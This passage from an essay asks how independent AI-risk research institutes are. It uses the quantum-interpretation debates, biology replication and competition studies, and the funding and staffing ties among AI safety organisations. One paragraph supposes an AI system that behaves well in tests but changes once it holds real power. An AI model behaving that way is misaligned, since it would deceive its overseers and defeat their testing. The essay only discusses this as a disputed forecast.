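The philosopher James Cushing argued in a 1994 book, which Loewer's article reviews, that Copenhagen won partly because it came first. Cushing imagined that de Broglie had answered Pauli's objections in the 1920s and that someone had discovered Bell's theorem in the same decade. Physicists might then have adopted the theory of guided particles, and would later have had little reason to replace it with one that was harder to understand. Cushing also used the case to argue that it may be impossible to decide between two serious theories on the evidence.

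Loewer is sympathetic but makes two objections. The first is that the theories are not exactly equivalent, because measurement collapses the wavefunction in the Copenhagen account, while in Bohm's the wavefunction never collapses. The two could in principle be distinguished by an extremely delicate measurement of a particle together with the instrument that had just measured it, but nobody knows how to make one. It would also be hard to say what result counted against Copenhagen, since its supporters have never specified when collapse happens.

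Loewer's second objection is that Cushing seems to end by calling the contest a draw. Loewer thinks Bohm's theory wins easily because it is clear where Copenhagen is vague. He adds that Bohm's theory has other clear rivals, including Everett's many worlds, and that there may never be a feasible experiment to decide between them.

Nobody can test Cushing's alternative history, but Loewer reports some support for the idea that an early lead can last. Philosophers of physics, who had different training and no experiments to run, hardly mentioned Bohm's theory before the 1990s. Many people even cited Bell's theorem as proof that theories like Bohm's were impossible, although Bell thought Bohm's theory better than Copenhagen. This repeated the mistake made with von Neumann's proof, which had also been cited as if it excluded more than it did.

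### Opinion after a century

In 2025 the journal *Nature* sent a survey to over 15,000 researchers with recent papers on quantum physics and to people at a centenary meeting. More than 1,100 responded. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (2025) reprints the results.

| Favoured interpretation | What it holds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Properties become definite when someone measures them | 36% |
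| Epistemic approaches | Quantum mechanics describes knowledge or information only | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every possible result happens, each in its own world | 15% |
| Bohm's theory | Particles always have positions, and a wave guides them | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | Wavefunctions occasionally collapse without any measurement | 4% |

Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, while the rest regarded it as adequate or as a useful tool. These shares are rough estimates, because the response rate was about 7% and people who care about the question were probably more likely to answer. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports that views were diverse at every career stage, so the retirement of an older generation has not produced agreement.

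Among respondents who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum physics, only 20% chose Copenhagen. Close study may have turned them against it, or dissatisfaction with it may have led them to study the subject. The same ambiguity arises when people who study AI risk give higher estimates of it than people who don't.

Most respondents (58%) expected experiments to help decide between the interpretations. One group argued in 2025 that the speed at which particles passed through a barrier did not fit Bohm's theory. Loewer had already rejected a similar proposal by Cushing, because the two theories give the same predictions for any result that an instrument records as a position. If he is right, the 2025 result should have another explanation.

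### Which of these disputes AI catastrophe resembles

Physicists can disagree about interpretations of quantum mechanics for a century with few practical consequences because they all do the same calculations. An engineer who believes in many worlds designs the same computer chip as one who doesn't. But the two sides in a disagreement about AI catastrophe expect different futures and often recommend different policies.

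Some of these disagreements resemble the one over von Neumann's proof. When a researcher argues from general principles that advanced AI must become dangerous, or that it can't, critics can examine the assumptions without waiting for an experiment, as Hermann did. She lacked readers, which an institute could provide for such critics by having staff work through the field's most-cited arguments and the published objections to them, including objections in journals its researchers don't normally read.

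Other disputes resemble the position before the first test of Bell's theorem, when the two sides made different predictions but nobody had run an experiment that could separate them. Suppose one institute expects that an AI system which behaves well in ordinary tests will still do so when it has real power, and another expects it to change. Further ordinary tests, like Kocher and Commins's measurements at 0° and 90°, could not separate the two views, because both institutes expect the system to pass. The institutes would have to agree on a condition that is safe to create and under which their predictions differ. They would also need to define that condition with a number, as Bohm did with his ten-trillionth of a second. Good results cannot refute a forecast that trouble will begin at some unspecified higher level of capability.

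The history of quantum physics doesn't support ignoring dissenters until they propose a test. Bohm's 1952 theory made no new predictions, so many physicists dismissed it as philosophy, but Bell arrived at his theorem by thinking about it. The physicists who tested the theorem could repeat their experiments as often as they liked, and a wrong result did no harm. Nobody could run a full trial of AI catastrophe that was both repeatable and harmless.

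## What measurements in biology show about independence and competition

The histories of sociology and physics are each a single case. Biologists, by contrast, have published tens of thousands of small, similar results and stored many of them in public databases. Researchers have used these records to test whether separate teams get more reliable results than overlapping ones, and to measure how racing each other affects teams' work.

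### Checking published claims against robots

A typical claim in toxicology is that a certain chemical makes cells use a certain gene less. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) took claims of this kind from a database that curators compile from journal articles. They looked up the same chemicals and genes in the results of LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots exposed cells to thousands of substances and recorded how gene activity changed. They could check 51,292 claims from 3,363 articles this way.

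Danchev and colleagues counted a claim as replicated if the robots' result went in the same direction. This is a weak test, since a guess would be right about half the time. When they shuffled the robots' results at random, 50.3% of the claims matched, compared with 55.6% for the real results. But only 41% of the effects the robots measured held up across different cells, doses and durations. Among those, 60.4% of the published claims replicated, and they used only these effects in the rest of their analysis.

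Claims with about seven supporting papers replicated 45.5% more often than chance, compared with 19.0% for claims that mostly rested on one paper. True claims tend to collect more papers because follow-up studies that fail often go unpublished.

Danchev and colleagues measured independence by comparing every pair of papers about the same claim. The overlap between two papers is the number of authors they share divided by the total number of distinct authors across both. Two papers with five authors each and two in common have eight distinct authors, so their overlap is 0.25. The independence score is 1 minus the average overlap across all pairs, which would be 0.75 if these were the only two papers. They calculated similar scores for the papers' methods and references.

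The study measured centralisation with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is zero if everyone who worked on a claim wrote the same number of papers about it, and higher if one scientist's name is on most of the papers while the others appear once.

Two papers with an author in common agreed about the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time, while papers by separate teams agreed 88.9% of the time. Separate teams disagreed about ten times as often. The comparison with the robots favoured the separate teams, although someone who had only the papers might have trusted the overlapping teams more. The table covers 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and a stable result from the robots.

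| Feature of the papers about a claim | Odds of replication, highest score relative to lowest | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.2 | 9.1 to 59.3 |
| Independence of authors | 6.3 | 4.1 to 9.8 |
| Independence of methods | 6.3 | 3.4 to 11.5 |
| Independence of references | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.48 |

These ratios compare odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by six doesn't make replication six times as likely. If the claims with the least independent authors had a 40% chance of replicating, the ratio would imply about 81% for those with the most independent authors. Each ratio compares the two ends of the scale. For two claims half the scale apart, the odds would differ by a factor of about 2.5, which would raise a 40% chance to about 63%.

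Each ratio also comes from a model that includes only one feature. When Danchev and colleagues put all the features into one model, centralisation and the amount of support accounted for most of the effect of the others. Teams that share authors also tend to share methods and reading, so it is hard to tell which kind of overlap is harmful. This is a serious gap for AI institutes, because two institutes can have entirely separate staff and still share their reading.

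The number of papers supporting a claim mattered much less when they all came from one circle. A claim with wide support from a centralised group was about as likely to replicate as a claim in a single paper, so the effective number of papers, in the sense used earlier, was not far above one.

Nobody assigned claims to teams at random, so something else could explain these results. Perhaps many separate teams do the easy experiments, while only a few specialists can do the difficult ones. Overlapping teams would then do worse because their questions were harder. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied in the robots' experiments, but this only partly solves the problem. A paper could also be right about the cells it studied and still count as a failure, because the robots tested the general claim.

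### What happens when a star scientist dies

Some claims may be studied by only one circle of researchers because outsiders keep away. Danchev and colleagues looked at 295 well-supported claims and found that research was much more centralised when a claim's original authors also helped write its first confirmation. They called this result exploratory.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) had a stronger test in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They examined the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. They found 452 eminent life scientists who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. These scientists had worked in 3,076 narrow subfields, defined by the topics of articles and not by who had cited or worked with whom. The economists compared these subfields with 31,142 others in which a similar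 scientist remained alive.

After a star's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 8.6%, which made up for the decline within five years. Neither count includes the star's own papers. Most of the growth was in influential work. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ended up in the top 1% by citations, but no more that ended up in the bottom quarter.

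The economists were surprised to find that the researchers who took over came from other fields, rather than from among the star's competitors within the subfield. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on different literature. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that did cite it did not rise. If AI risk works the same way, a new institute founded by people already in the field may add less variety than a few researchers from outside it.

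Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away while a star was alive mostly because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Stars' control over grants or journals doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Fewer than 1% of the stars who died sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Even after a star died, fewer outsiders entered if the subfield was close-knit or if the star's collaborators could limit access to money or publication. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to stay at the top of their fields "a bit too long".

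This study has no equivalent of the robots. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, and scientists can cite a mistaken paper for years. So the study provides good evidence that a dominant scientist affects who enters a subfield, but weaker evidence that the newcomers were right. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. The life sciences have very many researchers in neighbouring subfields who can move in, whereas AI risk has had few researchers at all.

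### Why the most promising proteins get the worst work

So far the evidence favours many separate teams, but these teams are often rivals and may hurry. Hill and Stein (2025) studied this in *Race to the Bottom*, first with a model and then with data on proteins.

In the model, two scientists may be working on the same project without knowing how far the other has got. Each first decides how much to invest in getting the project started. If she succeeds, she chooses how long to work on it, m, so as to maximise

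e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [π·a + (1 − π)·b]

P is the project's potential, or how much a perfect answer would be worth. Q(m) is the quality of the work, which improves with time, but more and more slowly. π is the chance of finishing first, a is the first team's share of the credit, and b is the second team's smaller share. The first factor discounts her reward at rate r, because she would rather have it soon.

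Taking longer improves Q but lowers π. A project's potential gives her no direct reason to hurry, because P multiplies the reward however long she takes. But high potential attracts rivals, and the threat of rivals makes everyone finish sooner. The model therefore predicts that the quality of scientists' work will be lowest on the most important questions.

Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. To find a shape, biologists usually grow crystals of the protein, expose them to X-rays, and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. The archive then calculates or checks several measures of how well they did it, so the authors can't exaggerate. Hill and Stein combined three of these into an index:

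- the resolution, or how fine the detail is;
- the fit between the model and a tenth of the data that the scientist had set aside;
- the share of the protein's building blocks that bend at implausible angles.

They estimated each protein's potential by predicting its citations from facts known in advance, such as which organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Scientists also finished work on them two and a half months sooner, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

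To account for the possibility that important proteins are harder to work on, Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which strongly predicts quality. The estimate shrank by only about 10%. They also compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups cared less about being first and published papers on about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other scientists. The two did work of similar quality on low-potential proteins, but the ordinary laboratories did worse on high-potential ones.

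| Comparison | Time spent | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High- and low-potential proteins in ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups | More than 4 months less | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Survey of 309 structural biologists: a rival is very likely or very unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

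The second row gives the best estimate of competition's effect. It depends on the assumption that important proteins are harder to the same degree for both kinds of team. The estimate could be too low, because the structural-genomics groups may also have competed a little.

Biologists in the survey in the last row were randomly told either that a rival was probably working on the same project or that this was unlikely. Random assignment makes it clear that competition caused the difference in their answers, but the survey measured what people said they would do, and only about a tenth of those invited answered. The effect on planned checks was small overall but was 5% to 10% for more demanding ones, such as repeating the key experiments. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found that competition shortened projects in every field covered, from ecology to optics, and reduced planned checks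 in nearly all of them.

Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with new crystals. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein counted between 18,963 and 54,816 repeated structures, depending on the definition. At $120,000 each, these would have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Using other prices widens the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

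The upper figures probably overstate the waste. They include every repeated structure, even if the quality did not improve, and some repeats are useful as checks or show the protein attached to another molecule. But none of the figures include the harm from waiting. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of a suggested standard of detail for designing drugs.

### What coming second costs

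How much scientists hurry should depend on what they lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured that loss in 1,611 races from the same archive. In each race, the losing team had submitted its finished structure before the winner's became public, so it could not have copied the result.

The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, which still gave them 44% of the pair's total. Losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. Their later work received 20% fewer citations, and the drop was larger for novices. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%.

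Scientists think losing is much worse than this. The 822 scientists Hill and Stein surveyed expected a losing paper to get 59% fewer citations. They also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, while the rate estimated from the archive is about 3%.

In the model, whether a scientist rushes depends partly on how much credit she believes she would lose by finishing second. Suppose she has a 90% chance of finishing first, and another month of work would reduce it to 80%. If finishing second would lose her 21% of the credit, the extra month is worthwhile as long as it improves the work by more than about 2%, ignoring the discount for delay. If she believes it would lose her 59%, the month has to improve the work by about 7%. An exaggerated fear of losing could therefore cause much of the rushing, and better information might reduce the rushing at little expense.

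These figures cover teams that had practically finished. They mostly leave out teams that gave up early because they expected to lose, so the total harm from competition could be greater.

### Separate teams with and without a race

Two teams whose errors are independent can still be racing, meaning that each expects to lose out if it finishes second.

In one race, scientists at the University of California, Irvine, and at Leiden University worked out the structure of the same protein complex without seeing each other's results. Irvine submitted its structure to the archive a week before Leiden and published in *Science*, while Leiden's paper came out later in a less prominent journal. During the review of that paper, the Leiden team compared the two structures and reported that the position of the two proteins was "essentially identical". Leiden's work therefore served as a check on Irvine's,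 although neither team had set out to replicate anything and Leiden had lost the race under the priority rule.

The harm from racing depends partly on whether anyone uses the second result. In the earlier example, institutes' errors have a common variance of 1 and a private variance of 3, so one careful team has an error variance of 4 and the average of two such teams has 2.5. Suppose a race makes both teams careless and raises the private variance to 4.5. The average of the two then has an error variance of 3.25, which is still better than one careful team. But a reader who looks only at the winner's paper gets an error variance of 5.5, which is worse than if there had been no rival.

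The result changes if both teams save time by skipping the same check, because the extra error is then common to both. If the common variance rises from 1 to 2.5 and the private variance stays at 3, the average of the two racing teams' estimates has an error variance of 4, the same as one careful team working alone.

Structural biologists once had an informal rule that when a team had grown crystals of a protein, other teams would not work on it. Hill and Stein's model supports this kind of rule, because in the model a second team adds nothing once the first has started. But the model assumes that quality depends only on time and that no team makes mistakes another could catch. If such mistakes are common, the rule stops teams from racing but also removes the second team that could catch them.

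*eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have said they won't penalise a paper because a similar one has just appeared. This is a better remedy for a field that needs replication, because it keeps the second team and makes its result easier to find. Hill and Stein don't call for less competition in general, since competition may also encourage effort and faster publication.

### Carrying the results over to AI catastrophe

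Hill and Stein list the conditions under which their results would apply to another field. Researchers must agree on which projects are promising and be able to tell this in advance. They must lose a lot by coming second, and extra time must reliably produce better work. Research on a newly released AI model may meet all of these conditions, since everyone can see that a first demonstration of dangerous behaviour would attract attention. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe fit less well, because another six months of thought may not make an estimate more accurate, and researchers may not lose much by publishing second.

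A larger difficulty is that the two studies with the clearest results had an outside standard. Without the robots' data, Danchev and colleagues would have had only the agreement between papers, and the overlapping teams would have looked more reliable. Hill and Stein might have had to judge proteins by citations if the archive had no quality measures, and the high-potential ones would have ranked highest. Prestige isn't always misleading, since Danchev and colleagues found that claims in prominent journals replicated somewhat more often. But nobody could have known which signs to trust without an outside standard.

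AI researchers can create such a standard for some questions by rerunning one another's tests of a model. Varying the conditions would also be wise, because fewer than half of the effects in the robots' data were stable. No comparable standard exists for estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which also makes rushed work more dangerous. Structural biologists could see which structures were poor and redo them, but a poor estimate of catastrophic risk may look the same as a good one.

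However, anyone with a list of the institutes' papers could calculate the overlap scores without an outside standard, by counting the authors, methods and references the institutes share. The scores would measure how separate the institutes are, but the evidence linking separation to accuracy would still have to come from biology.

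## Shared founders, funders, staff and co-authors

Two institutes with different directors and offices can still depend on the same donor, hire from the same training programme and publish with the same colleagues. Their accounts, staff lists and papers record many of these ties. Such ties could spread a single mistake to several institutes, although a tie alone doesn't prove that this has happened.

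### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of research on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants, estimates how much the main funders give to AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
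| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Many of these figures are guesses, and the bulletin counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its 2025 commitments at $351 million, using a slightly different definition. Either figure is about three-quarters of the table's 2025 total. Coefficient Giving's share should fall to about 57% in 2026, although its spending will more than double. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is growing faster, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has just started.

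Economists often measure a market's concentration by dividing one by the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. By this measure, the funders in the table were as concentrated as 1.7 equal funders in 2025 and should be as concentrated as 2.6 in 2026.

Some of the smaller funders are connected too. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the fund recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025, and 86% of about $34 million went to AI. A newer fund, Lightcone Commons, started with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), among others. The LTFF is now winding down, and *Closing the LTFF* says its managers will distribute much of the remaining balance through Lightcone Commons.

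### How much each institute depends on one donor

Institutes vary widely in how much they depend on Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress, is at one extreme. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022, which total about $50.1 million. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of this, or 96%. Without its latest grant of $22.7 million, its share would still be 92%. These figures exclude smaller gifts, one donation of unstated size, and paid work for clients such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government, so its share of Epoch AI's total income must be lower.

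GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* says Open Philanthropy has supplied most of the money for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Coefficient Giving is to give Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years.

MIRI's funding from Moskovitz and Tuna has been less steady. Their foundation once supported MIRI but later stopped funding several kinds of work, including MIRI's. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the institute set out to raise $6 million in December 2025 and got $3.4 million, of which $1.8 million came from small donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It then received two more large donations, including $10 million from Moskovitz.

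METR, by contrast, did not include Coefficient Giving among the supporters it named in late 2026. Those supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes a grant from a funding collective that includes the Gates Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. METR still shares some donors with other institutes, since it receives money through Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

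METR also takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Barnes had written earlier, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from such employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

FHI's funding sources changed over time. Sandberg reports that from 2005 to 2016, 60% of its funding came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums he lists for these sources total about £4.2 million and leave out a European research grant and one from the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, which is less than the 2018 grant alone.

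FHI had limited freedom to choose its topics even when it relied on several funders. In its early years it took on less relevant research to pay the bills, and Amlin's money was tied to work on insurance. Open Philanthropy's grants came with few conditions and let researchers set up their own teams. A single donor who shares an institute's aims can therefore give its staff more freedom than several who don't, at least until the donor's priorities change.

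### What a dominant donor can decide

A funder can shape a field by choosing which groups to fund, without trying to influence anyone's results. Suppose twenty teams want to start institutes, and ten start from one assumption about how AI will become dangerous while ten start from another. The main donor finds the first assumption more convincing and funds eight teams of the first kind and two of the second. If the first assumption is false, eight of the ten new institutes are wrong for the same reason, even though nobody changed their mind or hid a result.

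Coefficient Giving considers it part of its job to create organisations it thinks should exist, and in 2026 it launched a programme to find founders for them. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It has cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant to two. It approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first discussing it with the founder, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman. The funder gives good reasons for speed, but fewer people can now object before a grant is made.

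The head of this grantmaking programme writes that they now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, and gives this as one reason for spending faster. If the forecast is wrong, many institutes will have expanded too early at the same time, even if each has its own opinion about timing. Coefficient Giving reduces this risk somewhat by having one team plan for the next few years while other teams hedge.

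Groups that the main funders reject have few other sources of money. Arkose, which introduced experienced professionals to AI safety, held individual calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. *Arkose is closing* reports that the group applied to all the major funders of such work and several minor ones, received little or no feedback, and shut down for lack of money. The funders may have judged Arkose correctly, but if they rely on the same advice or assumptions, their rejections were not independent judgements.

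Coefficient Giving itself argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that the field needs more donors, partly because they could build a broader coalition behind AI safety.

### The same donor behind critics and judges

Some of the people who assess the institutes share a funder with them. Transformer, whose article on the field's insularity names groups with close ties to Coefficient Giving, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. Coefficient Giving has also supported the Forecasting Research Institute. Someone who checks the institutes' claims against Epoch AI's data, the forecasters' estimates and Transformer's reporting is therefore using three sources that share a donor.

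Yet the Transformer article criticises people whom its funder supports, so the tie did not prevent criticism. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford is a stronger example. After earlier support, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to it totalling about £2.4 million. The institute's list of publications includes David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* and *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, which both dispute arguments that support parts of the case for AI catastrophe.

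Another recipient is the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of claims about AI catastrophe. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark* reproduces a record of an $863,143 grant for a project he leads to measure how well AI can do AI research. The grant is less clearly a case of funding an opponent's argument, since both sides want to know the answer. But a sceptic will help choose the test, which is close to what the physicists needed when they looked for settings where two theories made different predictions.

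These cases show that a common donor can fund disagreement, but not how often this happens, because a list of grants omits critics who were turned down or never applied.

The UK AI Security Institute also funds research through the Alignment Project, which announced its first 60 grants as its total funding rose to £27 million. The project's partners include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Its total is about a tenth of the $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026. But governments also pay for their own institutes, AI companies pay for their safety teams, and universities pay many professors' salaries. The table of funders leaves out this spending, so Coefficient Giving's share of all funding for research on AI risk must be well below three-quarters.

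### People who have worked on several sides

METR's donors are unusually varied, but its staff are closely connected to the rest of the field. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and went on to lead safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Transformer, he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview and the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

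Others have had similar careers. Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute before he led Resolution. Allan Dafoe founded GovAI, moved to DeepMind and chairs GovAI's advisory board. Its rules require people with moderate or strong conflicts of interest to stay out of related decisions. METR lists Ryan Greenblatt among its technical staff, while Coefficient Giving described him in 2026 as Redwood's chief scientist, so he has either moved between the two or works for both.

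Many researchers have shared teachers before they take their first job. The MATS programme pairs newcomers with established researchers, and ARENA also trains people for alignment research. Transformer reports that a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism funds both. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as selective as Harvard. Such a programme can raise the standard of research wherever its graduates work. It also gives the people who select and teach them a large influence on which questions the next generation considers good.

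GovAI's annual report for 2025 lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went that year. A company, a legislature and a government testing body have different interests, so these alumni may come to see the same problem differently. At first, though, they will probably have read much of the same work.

Personal ties also affect hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger. This saves time for a small team, but if most teams recruit this way, people without such ties will find it hard to join any of them, however many there are.

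Geography makes such acquaintances more likely. According to Transformer, which gives no headcount, the field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. There are also research groups elsewhere, including in Montreal and Princeton. FHI spent its last years in an Oxford building it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits. GovAI offers shared working space and hosts networking events at its new London office.

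One benefit of close ties is that a researcher who has worked at two institutes knows how each gets its results and whom to ask about a doubtful one. In sociology, Chicago's hiring of Columbia graduates was a sign that the two departments had not fragmented, and movement between AI institutes is similar evidence. This movement prevents fragmentation, but it also makes the institutes more likely to share assumptions.

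### Who publishes with whom

The most detailed network study in this area, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), compares two larger communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics mostly studies present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the authors into safety, ethics and mixed groups by the keywords in their papers, and linked any two who had written together. Dropping authors with only one paper left 4,564.

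In this network, 83.1% of links joined authors from the same group. The share was 73.5% among safety researchers' links and 68.2% among ethics researchers' links. The overall share is higher than both because a link between the groups counts once in the total but lowers both groups' percentages.

These three numbers match to the decimal if the calculation covers just two groups. This suggests that Roytburg and Miller left mixed authors out of the 83.1% or assigned each of them to one side, although mixed authors made up 51% of the network. If so, the figure overstates how divided the whole network is. The division is still real, because if two groups with these numbers of links were connected at random, only about half of the links would fall within a group.

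Roytburg and Miller also found that few people connect the groups. The 1% of authors with the most links lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. This is weak evidence that the connection is fragile, because any network with a few very productive authors will have such hubs. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and kept the links, the figure was still 52.9%. A clearer sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five links, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

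Danchev and colleagues found that biological claims were more reliable when the papers behind them had few authors in common, so low co-authorship does not necessarily mean poor checking. Safety and ethics researchers could check each other's claims independently if they tested the same ones, but like the sociologists of Chicago and Harvard, they mostly work separately on different questions. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers attack models to provoke catastrophic failures, while ethics researchers audit systems for hidden bias, and the two groups have almost no standards in common.

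Nobody seems to have drawn a comparable map of the institutes. The conference data would be a poor basis for such a map, because Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and industry reports, where much of the institutes' work appears. The AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual conferences. According to Transformer, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

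Many researchers post on the LessWrong forum, which grew out of a blog that FHI helped start in 2006. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people once existing members trust them, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Discussion there can be quick and detailed. If researchers at several institutes read and comment on the same draft before it is published, counting authors will miss most of what they share.

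### What happened when institutes closed

Closures offer a rough test of whether having several institutes protects a line of research. FHI's closure was not caused by donors losing interest; the faculty's hiring freeze left much of the institute's £13.3 million grant unspent. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough describes both sides of the quarrel between FHI and Oxford. FHI's staff believed that the faculty wanted to throttle the institute. The university found FHI difficult to deal with, and one senior researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford.

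Most of the AI research at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could continue elsewhere when the institute closed. Its governance team had already left to form GovAI, and Katja Grace and others had begun the project that became AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at FHI, later led alignment work at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. After the closure, Toby Ord studied AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, Stuart Armstrong worked on safe AI at a start-up he had co-founded, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. FHI's closing statement says that companies, governments, nonprofits and universities now pursue topics that were once marginal within a philosophy department.

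Other work suffered. During the pandemic, Jan Kulveit wanted to extend an FHI forecasting project worldwide, and a donor offered to pay for it. The extension never happened because the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. Sandberg's research on the physical limits of future civilisations depends heavily on a large book he had not published when FHI closed. The closure also broke up FHI's mixture of people. At the wake, Ord said that perhaps nothing would replace that kind of organisation.

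This is good evidence that ideas can outlive an institute once other organisations want them. It is weaker evidence that ideas nobody else wants can survive, and FHI was set up to protect those. Ough also traces mainly well-known people, so anyone who left the field would be hard to see. FHI's descendants all began with some of the same teachers and assumptions, so its break-up increased the number of organisations more than the range of ideas they started from.

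The closure of the Global Priorities Institute at the end of July 2025 may have a greater effect on debate between people who disagree about AI risk. Months earlier, Ough had cited it as a comparable institute that had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. The institute expects interested researchers elsewhere to continue its work, and its papers remain available. But critics of the case for AI catastrophe have lost a place where they worked beside people who accepted it, and few other institutes seem to have been set up that way.

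The Next Web lists two teams that OpenAI closed after its superalignment team, which had studied long-term threats from AI, came to an end in 2024: AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026, after 16 months. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, the company said that the Mission Alignment team's other six or seven members had moved to similar work within OpenAI, but a spokesperson couldn't say where. Outsiders can no longer easily tell whether the team's research continues. When Leike left OpenAI, he could carry on his work in public view because the field had a second employer, Anthropic, that he could join.

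### From shared ties to shared errors

None of these records gives a value for ρ, the correlation between institutes' errors. Two institutes that share a donor could make unrelated mistakes if they use different evidence and the donor didn't choose them for their conclusions. Staff who learned from the same people could lead institutes with different donors to make the same mistake. Danchev and colleagues measured shared authors, methods and references, not shared funders, so their results support concern about METR's staff ties more directly than concern about Epoch AI's funding.

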